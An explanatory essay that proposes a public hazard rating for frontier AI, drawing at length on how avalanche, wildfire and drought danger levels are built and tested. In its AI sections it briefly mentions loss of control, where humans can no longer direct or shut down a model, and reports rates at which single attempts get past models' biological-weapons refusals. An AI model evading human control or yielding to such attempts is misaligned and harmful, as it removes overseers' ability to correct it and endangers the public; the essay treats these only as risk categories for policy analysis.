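# Hazard ratings for frontier AI: rating dangerous conditions instead of predicting incidents

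## What is a hazard rating, and how does it differ from a prediction?

A hazard rating is a public, regularly updated level that shows how dangerous current conditions are. Avalanche services publish one daily in winter, and wildfire and drought agencies publish their own. They don't try to predict which slope will slide or which forest will burn. A similar rating could cover the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Whether it would inform people better than predictions of particular AI incidents depends partly on what kind of statement a rating is.

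After two days of snow and wind in the mountains, an observer announces one morning that the slope below the north ridge will slide by noon. The avalanche service rates the danger above the tree line as "considerable", the third of five levels. A villager who wants people to take avalanches more seriously puts up a clock face set to three minutes to midnight. All three mean to warn the same skiers, but they have committed themselves to different things.

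The observer has made an event prediction: a statement that a specified event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, within a stated time. The US Geological Survey is strict about such claims. According to the USGS's *ShakeAlert* (2018), an earthquake prediction must give the date and time, the location and the magnitude. Self-styled earthquake predictors tend to claim success when any quake remotely fits, even if the place or the size was wildly off. The slope observer has left no such room, and at noon anyone with binoculars can settle the matter. Had the observer announced a 30 per cent chance of a slide by noon, one morning would settle nothing. A critic would have to collect many such statements and see whether about three in ten came true. That match between stated probabilities and how often the events then occur is called calibration. (The USGS keeps the word "prediction"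 for the flat statement and calls the version with odds a forecast, but both concern a specified event and a deadline.)

The avalanche service's rating covers a whole region and makes no claim about the slope below the north ridge. *Towards a Dictionary of Avalanche Forecasting* (Schweizer, Reuter and Mitterer, 2023) explains that forecasters cannot supply information for a single slope, because that would mean predicting the time and place of one avalanche. They can assess avalanche activity, meaning the likely number, type and size of avalanches across a region of roughly 100 square kilometres or more, usually over the next 24 hours. According to *Danger levels*, the Swiss avalanche institute SLF's guide to its scale, "considerable" means that people can easily trigger avalanches, particularly on steep slopes, and that some avalanches can release by themselves. The rating still stands if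 the slope below the ridge holds all day. Even at the two highest levels, Schweizer and colleagues note, the chance that a given path releases naturally is often 0.1 or less. The rating would look wrong if stability tests found strong snow throughout the region and skiers crossed one steep slope after another without triggering an avalanche.

A forecaster can know more about a region than about any slope in it. Suppose a region has 100 avalanche paths, each with a 0.1 chance of releasing today. A prediction that any given path will slide has a 0.9 chance of being wrong. But the expected number of slides in the region is 100 × 0.1 = 10, and if the paths were independent, the chance of no slides at all would be 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Real paths are not independent, since the same storm loads all of them, so a day with no slides is more likely than that, but predicting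 at least one slide in the region is still far safer than predicting one on a particular path.

A rating is still a kind of forecast. SLF tells its readers that the published level is always a prediction and that they should check it on site. The prediction is about conditions across many slopes.

The villager's clock face is a symbolic clock, a public display of danger as time left before midnight, which experts set by judgment. The best known is the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its hands closer to midnight than ever before (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The Bulletin described the Clock as "not a forecasting tool" in an older Q&A reposted by the peace-journalism outlet TRANSCEND. People who set such a clock are judging whether things have got worse or better. Critics can dispute that judgment, but no survey of slopes could show that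 the villager's clock should have been set to four minutes before midnight instead of three.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

In *Avalanche Hazard, Danger and Risk*, a 2008 paper for forecasters and mountain guides, Statham uses "hazard" and "danger" as synonyms but distinguishes them from "risk", although all three mean much the same thing in everyday English. A hazard is a source of potential harm. Avalanche hazard combines the likelihood that an avalanche releases with how destructive it would be. Exposure is who or what is in the avalanche's path, exactly where, and for how long.

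Vulnerability is how badly the exposed person or thing would suffer. Statham imagines an old tree and a person standing side by side. They face the same hazard, but on Canada's five-step scale of avalanche size a size 2 may be enough to harm the person, while only a size 4 would harm the tree. Risk combines all of these. Schweizer and colleagues give the engineers' version:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

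Here hazard means the probability of the harmful event. If any factor is zero, the risk is zero, so Statham writes that there can be "hazard without risk, but not risk without hazard". Closing a road eliminates drivers' risk by removing their exposure, but the snow above remains as dangerous as before.

An avalanche bulletin covers only the first factor. SLF forecasters assess the danger without regard to who is in the area, so an empty glacier in a snowstorm and a popular touring route on a sunny weekend can get the same level, although the risk on the touring route is much greater. Skiers have to assess the other two factors themselves. A higher level does not necessarily mean more deaths. By SLF's count, around half of avalanche deaths occur at level 3 and only around 1 per cent at level 5. Level 5 is very rare, and presumably few people go touring when it is in force.

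Hazard and exposure are not perfectly separate, even for snow. More than 90 per cent of winter sports enthusiasts buried by slab avalanches set off the slide themselves or had a companion who did. The people exposed to the hazard also released it, and the same is true of some users of AI systems.

An ordinal scale has levels with an order but no fixed distance between them. Avalanche level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Danger Scale*, a guide to the North American avalanche levels, describes the danger as rising exponentially from one level to the next, so a reader who imagines evenly spaced steps will underestimate the top of the scale. A composite index combines several measurements into one number, as a consumer price index does with the prices of rent, food and fuel. A trigger is an action that follows by rule when a rating reaches a set level, such as closing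 a mountain pass whenever avalanche danger reaches 4.

### Frontier AI and its severe harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini qualify because each can draft a letter, write software and answer a question about chemistry, while a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

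Discussions of the worst harms such models could cause usually focus on four kinds. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, names and defines them. The first is that a model could make it much easier for a malicious person to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is cyberattacks on a scale that could reach power grids and other critical systems. The third is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fourth is manipulation, which the Code defines as strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

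OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives an idea of what "severe" means. Its definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The lists of hazards differ slightly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts chemical, biological, manipulation and loss-of-control hazards under "catastrophic risks" but security under "general risks".

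### Rating conditions, models and companies

Under the proposal, a public body would regularly rate the conditions for severe harm from frontier AI, much as an avalanche service rates avalanche danger in a mountain region. It would base its ratings on how capable the systems are, how widely they are deployed and where safeguards are lacking.

A capability level describes what a model can do in a field where it could cause or enable serious harm, such as how far it could guide a novice towards making a working pathogen. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies capability levels at which the company's models may pose severe risks. Deployment breadth is how many people and organisations use AI systems, with what permissions and in which settings. The same model is more broadly deployed when it can use a company's email and payment systems than when it only answers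 questions in a browser. The safeguard gap is the difference between the protection a capability requires and the protection in place. The gap is wide if a model can help build a weapon and a persistent user can get past its refusals in an afternoon.

A published rating might read "cyberattack: considerable, up one level since last month". It would not specify which hospital will lose its records, or when.

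Regulators are already familiar with these factors. The European Commission's chapter lists potential sources of large-scale risk, including offensive cyber capabilities, the number of business users and end-users, how a company releases its model, and how easily an attacker can remove the guardrails. But under the Code, each company assesses its own models and reports to the EU's AI Office, whereas a hazard rating would cover all the companies together and inform the public.

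By Statham's definitions, the proposed rating measures somewhat more than hazard. Capabilities and weak safeguards are part of hazard because they affect how likely a harmful event is to start and how large it could be. Deployment breadth is both hazard and exposure. Each new user might misuse a system or lose control of it, which adds to the hazard, but also depends on the system and could suffer when it fails, which is exposure. In this respect, AI users are like skiers who set off their own avalanches. Unlike people who don't ski, though, people who don't use AI can't protect themselves by staying home, since an engineered pathogen or a failed power grid could still harm them there.

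Several existing scorecards resemble hazard ratings but rate models or companies rather than dangerous conditions. Gray Swan rates single models and had 78 model reports online in early December 2026. One of its tests measures how often a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. The rate was 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. These figures help readers compare the two models but don't show how many people use either one or for what. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies. Anthropic came top, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Even the "common hazard scale" in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would sort models into levels and attach required safeguards to each.

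Conditions can change while all of these scores stay the same. Suppose no company released a new model for six months, but a hundred million people gave AI agents their passwords in that time. The situation would be more dangerous, even though every model report and company grade could be unchanged. Conversely, a company with a failing grade may add little to the overall danger if it has hardly any users. In avalanche terms, a model report is like a stability test in one snow pit, and a company grade is like an inspection of one resort's ski patrol. A forecaster would find both useful but would still have to work out the danger level for the region.

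### Why prefer one or the other?

People who favour ratings point out that investigators can measure, at least in part, the capabilities, user numbers and safeguards that already exist. A severe AI incident also depends on who attempts what, on which day, and on whether some defence happens to hold, which are harder to know in advance. The USGS has made a similar choice with earthquakes. It has never predicted a major one, does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future, and puts its effort into long-term mitigation and safer structures. Officials can also attach advice to each level of a standing rating. SLF's avalanche advice ranges from crossing extremely steep slopes one person at a time at level 1 to staying on open runs and trails at level 5. A rating can rise before anyone gets hurt, which matters because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems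 improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected, and one that moves early may lock in measures that don't work.

People who favour predictions want forecasts that can be checked. Others can score a prediction that gives an event, a date and a probability, whereas the issuer of a "considerable" rating can reinterpret it later. Avalanche services can check their ratings against many slopes, but severe AI incidents are few, so an AI rating might be wrong for years before anyone could tell. Planners can also use predictions in calculations. An insurer can multiply a probability by a loss, but cannot multiply "level 3" by anything. Bengio and colleagues added more specific forecasts and scenarios to their 2026 edition for policymakers, and the European Commission's chapter asks companies to estimate when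 they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A correct prediction can also save lives. The USGS recounts a Chinese earthquake forecast from several decades ago, based on small tremors and strange animal behaviour, that led many people to sleep outdoors and survive. A general rating of the region's danger would have been a poor substitute for them, although China's next large earthquake came with no such signs and killed thousands.

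## How is an avalanche danger rating made, and how accurate is it?

An avalanche danger rating is an expert judgment. Forecasters gather reports on snow, weather and recent avalanches, work through standard questions and tables, and choose one of five levels for the coming day. No instrument measures avalanche danger, so nobody can check a rating against a measurement, as they can with a forecast temperature. Researchers have instead studied whether forecasters agree with each other, whether statistical models reproduce their ratings, and whether skiers face more risk when the level is higher. The levels separate safer days from more dangerous ones well, but forecasters often disagree about which of two neighbouring levels fits.

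### Four questions about the snow

North American forecasters use the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard, which Statham and other avalanche professionals introduced in 2010 and described at length in a 2018 paper. *Exploring the link between the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard...* (Clark, 2019) explains how Canadian forecasters apply it. They answer the model's four questions in order.

Forecasters start with the type of avalanche problem. The model has nine types, and each requires different precautions. A storm slab is new snow that has not yet bonded to the surface below, and the usual advice is to stay out of avalanche terrain until it settles, which can take up to a day after the storm. A persistent slab lies on a weak layer buried inside the snowpack. Waiting a day doesn't help much with this type, so skiers have to avoid the slopes or elevations that have the weak layer.

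Next, forecasters identify where the problem is by elevation band (alpine, treeline or below treeline) and by the compass directions that the affected slopes face. For example, wind slabs usually form on the sheltered side of a ridge, and wet-snow problems are more common on sunny slopes.

Then they estimate how likely avalanches are by combining how easily the snow releases ("unreactive", "stubborn", "reactive" or "touchy") with how widely the problem is distributed ("isolated", "specific" or "widespread"). A table converts each pair into a likelihood term. Reactive snow makes avalanches "possible" if the problem is isolated and "very likely" if it is widespread. Touchy snow with a widespread problem makes them "almost certain".

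Finally, they estimate how big the avalanches will be. Canadian forecasters use a scale on which size 1 is relatively harmless to people, size 2 can kill a person, size 3 can destroy a car and size 5 can destroy a village.

Forecasters enter a minimum, a typical and a maximum value for both avalanche likelihood and avalanche size, and plot the result as a rectangle on a chart. A large rectangle means that conditions vary a lot or that the forecaster is unsure. A bulletin can include up to three avalanche problems, each with its own rectangle.

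By design, the model has no rule for converting rectangles into a danger level, so Canadian forecasters look at the chart and choose a level themselves.

### How likely is "likely"?

The likelihood terms have no official numerical values, and their meaning depends on the size of the area. Statham and colleagues wrote that a 1 per cent chance of an avalanche on a single slope could count as likely, while a 10 per cent chance of one anywhere in a region could count as unlikely. In an earlier survey, avalanche professionals assigned very different probabilities to the same words.

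In *Assessing and Communicating Likelihood and Probability of Snow Avalanches* (2024), Thumlert, Stefan and Langeland propose numerical ranges for the likelihood terms. "Likely" would mean that each start zone (the part of a slope where an avalanche begins) where the problem exists has a 50 to 75 per cent chance of releasing during the forecast period. "Very likely" would mean above 75 per cent, "possible" 5 to 50 per cent, and "unlikely" 0.1 to 5 per cent.

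Their example is an area of about 300 square kilometres around Davos in Switzerland, with roughly 1,000 start zones. Suppose a weak layer exists only on south-facing slopes at treeline and above. That leaves about 1,000 × 0.66 × 0.25 = 165 start zones. If each has a 60 per cent chance of releasing, the forecaster should expect about 100 avalanches. Someone who applied the 60 per cent to every start zone would expect 600.

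Thumlert and colleagues ask whether the percentages in their proposed definitions are too high for real conditions. In two extreme avalanche situations near Davos, other researchers found avalanches in only 13 per cent of the potential release area. This figure measures area, so it understates the share of start zones that released, but it is still far below 60 per cent. Lowering the percentages would create a different problem, because most people take "likely" to mean more than an even chance.

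### The European matrix

European forecasters have shared a five-level danger scale since 1993, but its short descriptions don't cover every condition. Level 2 applies when the snow is only moderately well bonded on some steep slopes, and level 3 when it is moderately to poorly bonded on many. The scale has no level for snow that is moderately to poorly bonded on only some steep slopes.

The European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), an association of the national and regional services, fills these gaps with a look-up table called the EAWS Matrix. Müller, Techel and Mitterer (2025), in *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool to determine the regional avalanche danger level*, describe how forecasters developed the current version, which the association adopted in 2022 and revised in 2025. It has three inputs:

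- **Snowpack stability** describes how easily the snow releases at a given point. In "very poor" snow, avalanches can start by themselves. In "poor" snow a single skier can typically set one off, "fair" snow is difficult to trigger, and "good" snow is stable.
- **Frequency** describes how common the points with the weakest stability are: "many", "some", "a few", or "none or nearly none".
- **Avalanche size** is the largest size that forecasters have to reckon with, from 1 to 5.

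If the weakest snow in the region has "good" stability, the danger level is 1. Otherwise, the level comes from a table with 45 cells, one for each combination of three stability classes, three frequencies and five avalanche sizes. Each cell holds a danger level, and some hold a second level in brackets.

The levels in the cells come from forecasters' opinions. In 2022 the working group asked forecasters across Europe to fill in the table independently. Those who were unsure could name two levels, which counted for two-thirds and one-third of a vote. The group received 60 responses, added 14 from its own members and two it derived from Swiss data, and then took the median for each cell.

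The 76 responses differed considerably. On average, 67 per cent of the votes for a cell went to one level, and most of the rest went to one other. Respondents agreed almost completely at the extremes. For very poor stability at many points with size 5 avalanches, 99 per cent of the vote went to level 5. But 27 of the 45 cells were given a second level in brackets. Answers also varied by country. Scottish forecasters' average answers put five cells at level 5, while those of Norwegian and Swiss forecasters put only two there.

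Warning services then tested the matrix in daily forecasting over three winters. Forecasters almost never used some of the cells, so the working group removed the colour from six of them to show that experience had not confirmed their levels. In four other cells, forecasters had almost always chosen the same level, so the group deleted the alternative level in brackets. About half of the cells still contain two levels.

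Of the three inputs, stability and its frequency mostly determine the danger level. Avalanche sizes hardly differ between levels 1, 2 and 3, according to Schweizer and colleagues, and larger avalanches help distinguish the levels only near the top of the scale.

A table like this lets experts combine different kinds of factors without a formula, so it could be a model for combining AI capabilities, deployment and safeguards. But it is useful only to the extent that the people who fill it in agree.

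### An invented day

The following day is invented, but the levels come from the published matrix.

It is a Tuesday in February. Since Monday, 35 centimetres of snow have fallen with a strong west wind, and more is due overnight. Three weeks ago, a layer of frost crystals formed on the surface, and later snowfalls buried it. Two observers report fresh avalanches on east-facing slopes above the treeline that nobody triggered, each big enough to bury a person. On a shaded slope further down the valley, a mountain guide isolates a block of snow and steps onto it with skis, and the block slides off on the old frost layer. In similar tests elsewhere, the block stays in place.

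The forecaster identifies fresh wind slabs and the old weak layer as the two problems. For the wind slabs, she starts at the most dangerous end of the matrix. Avalanches have released by themselves, so stability is "very poor". The reports all come from gullies and the ground just below ridges, so she chooses "some" for frequency. The avalanches so far have been size 2, but the overnight snow could produce size 3.

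For the old layer, she rules out "very poor" because no avalanche has released on it without a trigger. The guide's test indicates "poor". She again chooses "some", with avalanches up to size 2.

| Problem | Weakest stability | Frequency | Largest size | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind slabs, as observed | very poor | some | 2 | 3 |
| Wind slabs after more snow | very poor | some | 3 | 3 (4) |
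| Old weak layer | poor | some | 2 | 2 (3) |

When there are several problems, the highest level among them becomes the rating. That gives 3, "considerable", though 4 would also be defensible. If both problems affected the same slopes, the combined danger might justify a higher level than either alone. Here they are mostly in different places, so she proposes level 3 for Wednesday.

A colleague might read the same reports but expect the wind to have loaded many slopes instead of some. With size 3 avalanches, the colleague's cell would be rated 4. The two forecasters agree about the weather, the stability and the size, but one would publish "considerable" and the other "high". Müller and colleagues describe "some" as a broad class with indistinct boundaries on both sides. They also name two cells that forecasters keep assigning to different levels. These are the wind slabs after more snow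 and the old weak layer in the table above.

In Switzerland, three forecasters at the avalanche institute SLF assess the danger independently each day and reconcile their views at a 3 pm briefing, according to Ottmer's *Artificial intelligence and avalanche warning*. Since the winter of 2021/22, they have then compared the result with the output of a machine-learning model that uses weather data and other measurements. If the model gives a different level, they re-examine their own and sometimes change it. They find the model especially useful for drawing the boundaries between regions with different levels.

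### What makes the rating testable

A regional rating covers many slopes, so a single day provides a lot of evidence about its accuracy. Thumlert and colleagues imagine a forecaster who expects a warm storm to hit a widespread, easily triggered weak layer in the snow. After the storm the sky clears, and the forecaster can see that only one slope has avalanched. They write that most experienced forecasters would consider that forecast wrong.

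Avalanche services publish a new forecast each day. Avalanche Canada and Parks Canada, the two main agencies that publish Canadian bulletins, cover 17 regions in western Canada. Between 2012 and 2018, they issued 14,265 bulletins in the months from December to mid-April alone. With that many, researchers can look for patterns that a single winter would not reveal, such as a service that regularly rates the danger too high. Observers in the field also report what they find, including avalanches, cracks shooting through the snow and the results of stability tests. Swiss observers also send in their own estimate of the local danger level.

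Storms hide the slopes when avalanches are most likely, so the evidence for checking a rating is incomplete. A warning can also remove the evidence that would confirm it, because skiers who stay off dangerous slopes won't trigger avalanches there. For this reason, Schweizer and colleagues prefer to define the levels by the stability of the snow instead of the number of avalanches people trigger. The official definitions also mostly refer to qualities that nobody can measure directly. *Avalanche danger level characteristics from field observations of snow instability* (Schweizer, Mitterer and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets out to describe the levels by what observers can see in the field.

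An AI rating would cover the whole world, so its issuer would have only one case to check it against, rather than 17 regions. But tests of models' capabilities and safeguards could at least show whether the inputs to the rating were right.

### Do forecasters agree?

About 30 forecast centres cover the European Alps, so a skier who crosses a border may read two bulletins for the same mountains. *Spatial consistency and bias in avalanche forecasts* (Techel, Mitterer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the centres apply the danger scale consistently. It used the highest danger level forecast for each region and day, published as *Forecast avalanche danger level European Alps 2011 - 2015* (Techel, 2018). Snow conditions rarely change abruptly at a national border, so if the levels often do, the centres are probably applying the scale differently. The researchers found differences between the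 centres and called for more harmonised forecasts across the Alps. Comparing forecasts can't show which of two neighbours was right, and some differences will be real, because a border can follow a ridge with different weather on each side.

Surveys avoid that difficulty by giving every forecaster the same situation. In 2016 Lazar and colleagues gave North American forecasters ten descriptions of snow and weather. Clark reports that the forecasters largely agreed on the lowest and highest danger levels but differed substantially around "moderate" and "considerable". The ski website PowderGuide describes another, international scenario survey, in which forecasters agreed most at low and moderate danger and less above that. They had particular trouble with wet snow and old weak layers. Both surveys probably exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because working forecasters follow the snowpack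 all season and a written scenario can't include that knowledge.

Clark studied real Canadian bulletins, which rate three elevation bands separately. They provided 42,589 assessments with both the forecaster's answers to the four questions and the danger level. Clark used these to train decision trees, which are models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the typical avalanche is larger than size 1.5. If forecasters always turned the same answers into the same level, the trees should have reproduced nearly all of the ratings. They reproduced 63 per cent when there was one avalanche problem, and 61 and 75 per cent for two common pairs of problems.

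Some of the variation followed a pattern. For the same likelihood and size, forecasters gave storm slabs a higher danger level than other problems. They also rated identical problems as more dangerous in the alpine than at treeline or below, although the model's definitions don't call for this. The two agencies gave similar ratings, as did forecasters in different mountain ranges.

But even when the problem type, likelihood, size, elevation, slope direction, mountain range and agency were the same, the ratings varied widely. Clark thinks the most likely cause is that forecasters are inconsistent, both with each other and from one day to the next. The study did not test this directly, because the trees had no information about who wrote each bulletin. The trees also used only the typical values for likelihood and size, not the minimum and maximum, so some ratings that look inconsistent may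 have had a good reason. But Clark tried other ways of representing likelihood and size, and the results barely improved.

The European matrix links forecasters' answers to a danger level, a link the Canadian forecasters lacked, but forecasters can still give different answers. According to Müller and colleagues, this disagreement about the inputs is now the main obstacle to more consistent ratings. They recommend better data, joint training and combining several forecasters' independent assessments, as the Swiss already do.

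Models that start from weather and snow data instead of forecasters' answers do about as well as Clark's best tree. Clark's review of earlier work reports that the best of several methods Schirmer, Lehning and Schweizer tried on simulated snowpacks gave the correct regional level 73 per cent of the time. Bellaire and Jamieson's trees for Rogers Pass in British Columbia matched between 70 and 77 per cent of the ratings, depending on elevation. These figures show that the levels follow the snow and weather to a considerable extent, but they are weaker evidence that the levels are right. Bellaire and Jamieson compared their results with forecasters' published levels, so a model that reproduced the forecasters' mistakes would have scored well. A model can also get a fair number of days right by always choosing the most common level.

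### Does the risk rise with the level?

Accidents provide a more independent test, since they happen after the forecast and don't depend on a forecaster's opinion. But researchers also need to know how many tours ended safely. Level 3 has the most deaths in Switzerland, possibly because many people tour on those days.

Earlier rules for planning ski tours relied mainly on accident records. *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk...* (Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues, 2021) also considered where, and how often, people had toured without an accident, as Accola explains in *Avalanche risk recalculated* (2022). The researchers took this information from GPS tracks, which allowed them to estimate the risk of touring at each danger level.

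The risk was more than five times as high at level 2 as at level 1, and about three times as high at level 3 as at level 2, according to PowderGuide's summary. A tour at level 3 was therefore roughly 15 times as risky as one at level 1. Winkler, Techel and Schmudlach (2022) write in *Lawinenrisiko auf Skitouren*, a later article for mountaineers, that the risk rises more steeply with the danger level than experts had assumed.

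This is the best evidence that the ratings work. If forecasters had assigned levels at random, there would have been no such increase. The real difference in danger between the levels may be even larger. If forecasters sometimes rate a level 2 day as 3 and a level 3 day as 2, their mistakes make the two levels look more alike than they are. And if skiers choose gentler slopes when the level is high, they reduce the risk at the higher levels, though how much is uncertain. The bulletin describes certain elevations and slope directions as most dangerous, and these make up the core zone. At level 3, 86 per cent of touring took place there, compared with 71 per cent at level 2. But the core zone is also larger at level 3, so the figures don't show that skiers were ignoring the bulletin.

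The same results show why disagreements between forecasters matter. When one service rates the same snow a 2 and its neighbour rates it a 3, that one-step difference means about three times the risk for someone planning a tour.

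## How do wildfire and drought ratings turn measurements into levels?

Avalanche forecasters choose a danger level by judgment, with tables to guide them. Fire agencies rely more on calculation. They put weather readings and estimates of how dry the vegetation is into equations, then sort the results into levels such as "high" or "extreme". The US Drought Monitor combines calculation and judgment, with computers ranking the measurements and one person drawing the map. In each system, someone has to set the boundaries between levels. American agencies mostly set them relative to past local conditions, while Australian fire agencies use fixed thresholds.

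### How the US system calculates fire danger

*Fire Danger*, a reference guide from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), explains the indices in the National Fire Danger Rating System. NWCG sets common standards for US fire agencies. The rating system dates from 1964 and, according to NWCG, was last updated in 2016.

The system uses temperature, humidity, wind and rain to estimate the moisture in living plants and in dead wood of several thicknesses. Twigs respond to the weather within about an hour, but thick logs take around 1,000 hours, or six weeks, so their moisture depends more on the season than on the day's weather. The system then combines these estimates with a standard description of the local vegetation to calculate how a fire would behave.

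The Spread Component is the theoretical speed of the fire's front in feet per minute. The Energy Release Component measures the heat that each square foot of the flaming front could give off, so a value of 24 means twice as much heat as a value of 12. Wind doesn't affect it, but it rises slowly as plants dry out, and managers can use it to plan one to three days ahead.

The Burning Index combines a fire's speed and heat, and is roughly the expected flame length in feet multiplied by ten. A fire rated 80 has eight-foot flames, twice as long as those of a fire rated 40, but is much more than twice as hard to contain. In a formula that the fire scientist George Byram published in 1959, a fire's intensity rises with flame length to the power of about 2.17, so doubling the flame length multiplies the intensity by about 4.5. The index also assumes the worst vegetation, weather and terrain in the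 area, so most fires will burn less fiercely than the rating indicates.

A fourth number, the Ignition Component, is the probability, from 0 to 100, that a burning ember will start a fire that crews have to fight.

The system's designers also included two more ambitious indices. One estimates how many fires people will start, and equals ten times the number expected that day per million acres. The other is the Fire Load Index, which the designers intended as the system's end product. It combines nearly everything, including lightning and human activity, into one number from 1 to 100 for the total effort of containing the day's fires. According to NWCG, few if any managers use the first index for daily decisions, and very few decisions rest on the second alone. Human activity changes too little from day to day to move the first index much. The same Fire Load value can mean different amounts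 of work in different places, and it doesn't show whether the problem is wind, lightning or dry logs. Managers rely instead on the numbers that describe conditions. A composite index for AI could have the same weakness if readers couldn't see what had moved it.

### Local history sets the level

A Burning Index of 60 means six-foot flames in both Florida and Montana, but roadside signs in the two states may show different danger levels. NWCG's *National Fire Danger Adjective Class Rating* defines these public levels as a way to normalise ratings across vegetation types, indices and weather stations. Local managers choose an index, calculate it for years of past weather, and set the breakpoints between levels at chosen percentiles of the results. A reading at the 90th percentile is higher than 90 per cent of past readings.

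Agencies in Washington state, for example, use the 90th and 97th percentiles of the Energy Release Component as breakpoints between classes. In a 150-day fire season with typical weather, about 15 days would exceed the lower breakpoint and four or five would exceed the upper one. The agencies then use a table to combine the day's class with the Ignition Component and assign one of five public levels: low, moderate, high, very high or extreme.

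Managers in neighbouring districts may choose different indices. In the early 2000s, about 90 per cent of stations used the Burning Index and the rest used the Energy Release Component, according to *Fire Potential / Fire Danger Maps*, an archived US Forest Service page. Only the Burning Index reacts to an afternoon's wind, so two signs that both read "high" could reflect different conditions.

The official descriptions of the levels don't fully fit percentiles either. In NWCG's *National Fire Danger Adjective Class Rating Code* (2009), "low" means that small embers do not easily start fires and that fires in woods creep or smoulder. That describes how fires behave, whereas the breakpoints are based on how unusual the day is. In a damp forest, fires may spread slowly even on the most unusual day of the year.

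Firefighters who travel between regions need to know what an index value means locally, so agencies print pocket cards that show how the index normally changes over the season in one area. At the morning briefing, the crew hears the day's forecast value and can find it on the card.

The National Weather Service issues a Red Flag Warning when strong wind, low humidity and dry vegetation coincide or are about to, usually within a day. A district can be rated "very high" for three weeks but be under a Red Flag Warning on only two afternoons. Like the danger levels, the warning describes conditions, but it covers a shorter period, so it suits short-term decisions such as postponing a planned burn or having extra crews on duty overnight.

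### Australia's scale goes past its maximum

Australia's older system used the same thresholds everywhere. In the 1950s and 1960s, the forester Alan McArthur lit experimental fires and recorded how fast they spread and how hard they were to put out. He turned the results into two slide rules, one for forests and one for grassland, that gave a fire danger index from 1 to 100. Many accounts say that he set 100 to match the fires of January 1939, which killed 71 people in Victoria. Hollis, Matthews and Fox-Hughes, in *Introduction to the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, say instead that 100 represented hypothetical worst-case summer weather. On either account, nobody expected values far above 100.

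In 1980 Noble and colleagues published equations that reproduced the slide rules. The one for forests is:

index = 2 × exp(−0.45 + 0.987 ln D − 0.0345 H + 0.0338 T + 0.0234 V)

D is a drought factor from 0 to 10, H is relative humidity in per cent, T is temperature in degrees Celsius and V is wind speed in kilometres per hour. The equation does not cap scores at 100. With the drought factor at 10, a day of 40°C, 15 per cent humidity and 55 km/h wind scores about 103, and a day of 45°C, 8 per cent humidity and 60 km/h wind scores about 175.

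Because the equation is exponential, small forecasting errors can change the index substantially. An extra 10 km/h of wind multiplies the index by exp(0.234), or about 1.26, which raises a forecast of 80 to 101. Hollis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that forecasts could be expected to vary by at least one danger level, with more uncertainty on the worst days.

On 7 February 2009, known as Black Saturday, the index rose well above 100 in parts of Victoria. Fires burned more than 450,000 hectares and killed 173 people. At the time, "extreme" was the highest level and began at 50, so residents would have heard the same rating for a score of 55 as for 150. Later that year the agencies added a top level called "catastrophic", or "code red" in Victoria, for forest scores of 100 and above. They also raised the thresholds for some existing levels, including "extreme", which moved from 50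 to 75.

The new level didn't fix the equations. McArthur's two models suited only about a third of Australia's vegetation types, and scientists couldn't add new findings to them. The levels had also never had consistent definitions. The International Association of Wildland Fire's *The future of forecasting fire danger*, by the developers of the replacement system, describes how fire managers interpreted the levels from their own experience or took the names at face value. Without an agreed meaning for "very high", nobody could properly test whether a "very high" forecast had been right.

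### Four levels with an action for each

The replacement, which the states and territories adopted on 1 September 2022, calculates fire behaviour directly. Its prototype used eight models of fire spread, for vegetation such as eucalypt forest, grassland and spinifex. It ran them every hour for squares 1.5 kilometres wide across the country. The results feed into the Fire Behaviour Index, which the *Fire Behaviour Index Technical Guide* (2023) describes as a single scale for all vegetation.

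The developers put the breakpoints where something changes for firefighters or residents. In forest, the second of the prototype's six operational categories covers typical conditions for planned burns. In the fourth, crews must stop a fire early to keep it from becoming large. In the sixth, loss of life and property is highly probable if a fire takes hold. A district's category was the level that the worst tenth of its squares reached or exceeded. This is also a percentile, but it compares places on the same day rather than today with past days.

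*New Fire Danger Ratings launching on 1 September 2022*, an announcement by Western Australia's fire service, DFES, describes the reduction in public fire danger levels from six to four. The National Emergency Management Agency's *Knowing The Australian Fire Danger Ratings Could Save Your Life* gives the official message for each level.

| Level | Fire Behaviour Index | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
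| Moderate | 12–23 | Plan and prepare |
| High | 24–49 | Be ready to act |
| Extreme | 50–99 | Act now to protect life and property |
| Catastrophic | 100 and above | Leave bushfire risk areas |

Below 12 the sign shows "no rating", which means that residents don't need to take special action.

The reasons for the simpler design came from a 2018 survey of 5,430 people about the old six-level system, reported in Kington's *Social Research Summary*. About 93 per cent recognised the system, but 61 per cent misunderstood its purpose, and most thought it showed how likely a fire was. Only 37 per cent used it, and 34 per cent had ever acted on it. While 72 per cent knew what to do at the top level, "catastrophic", only 33 per cent did for "extreme" and 24 per cent for "very high" and "severe".

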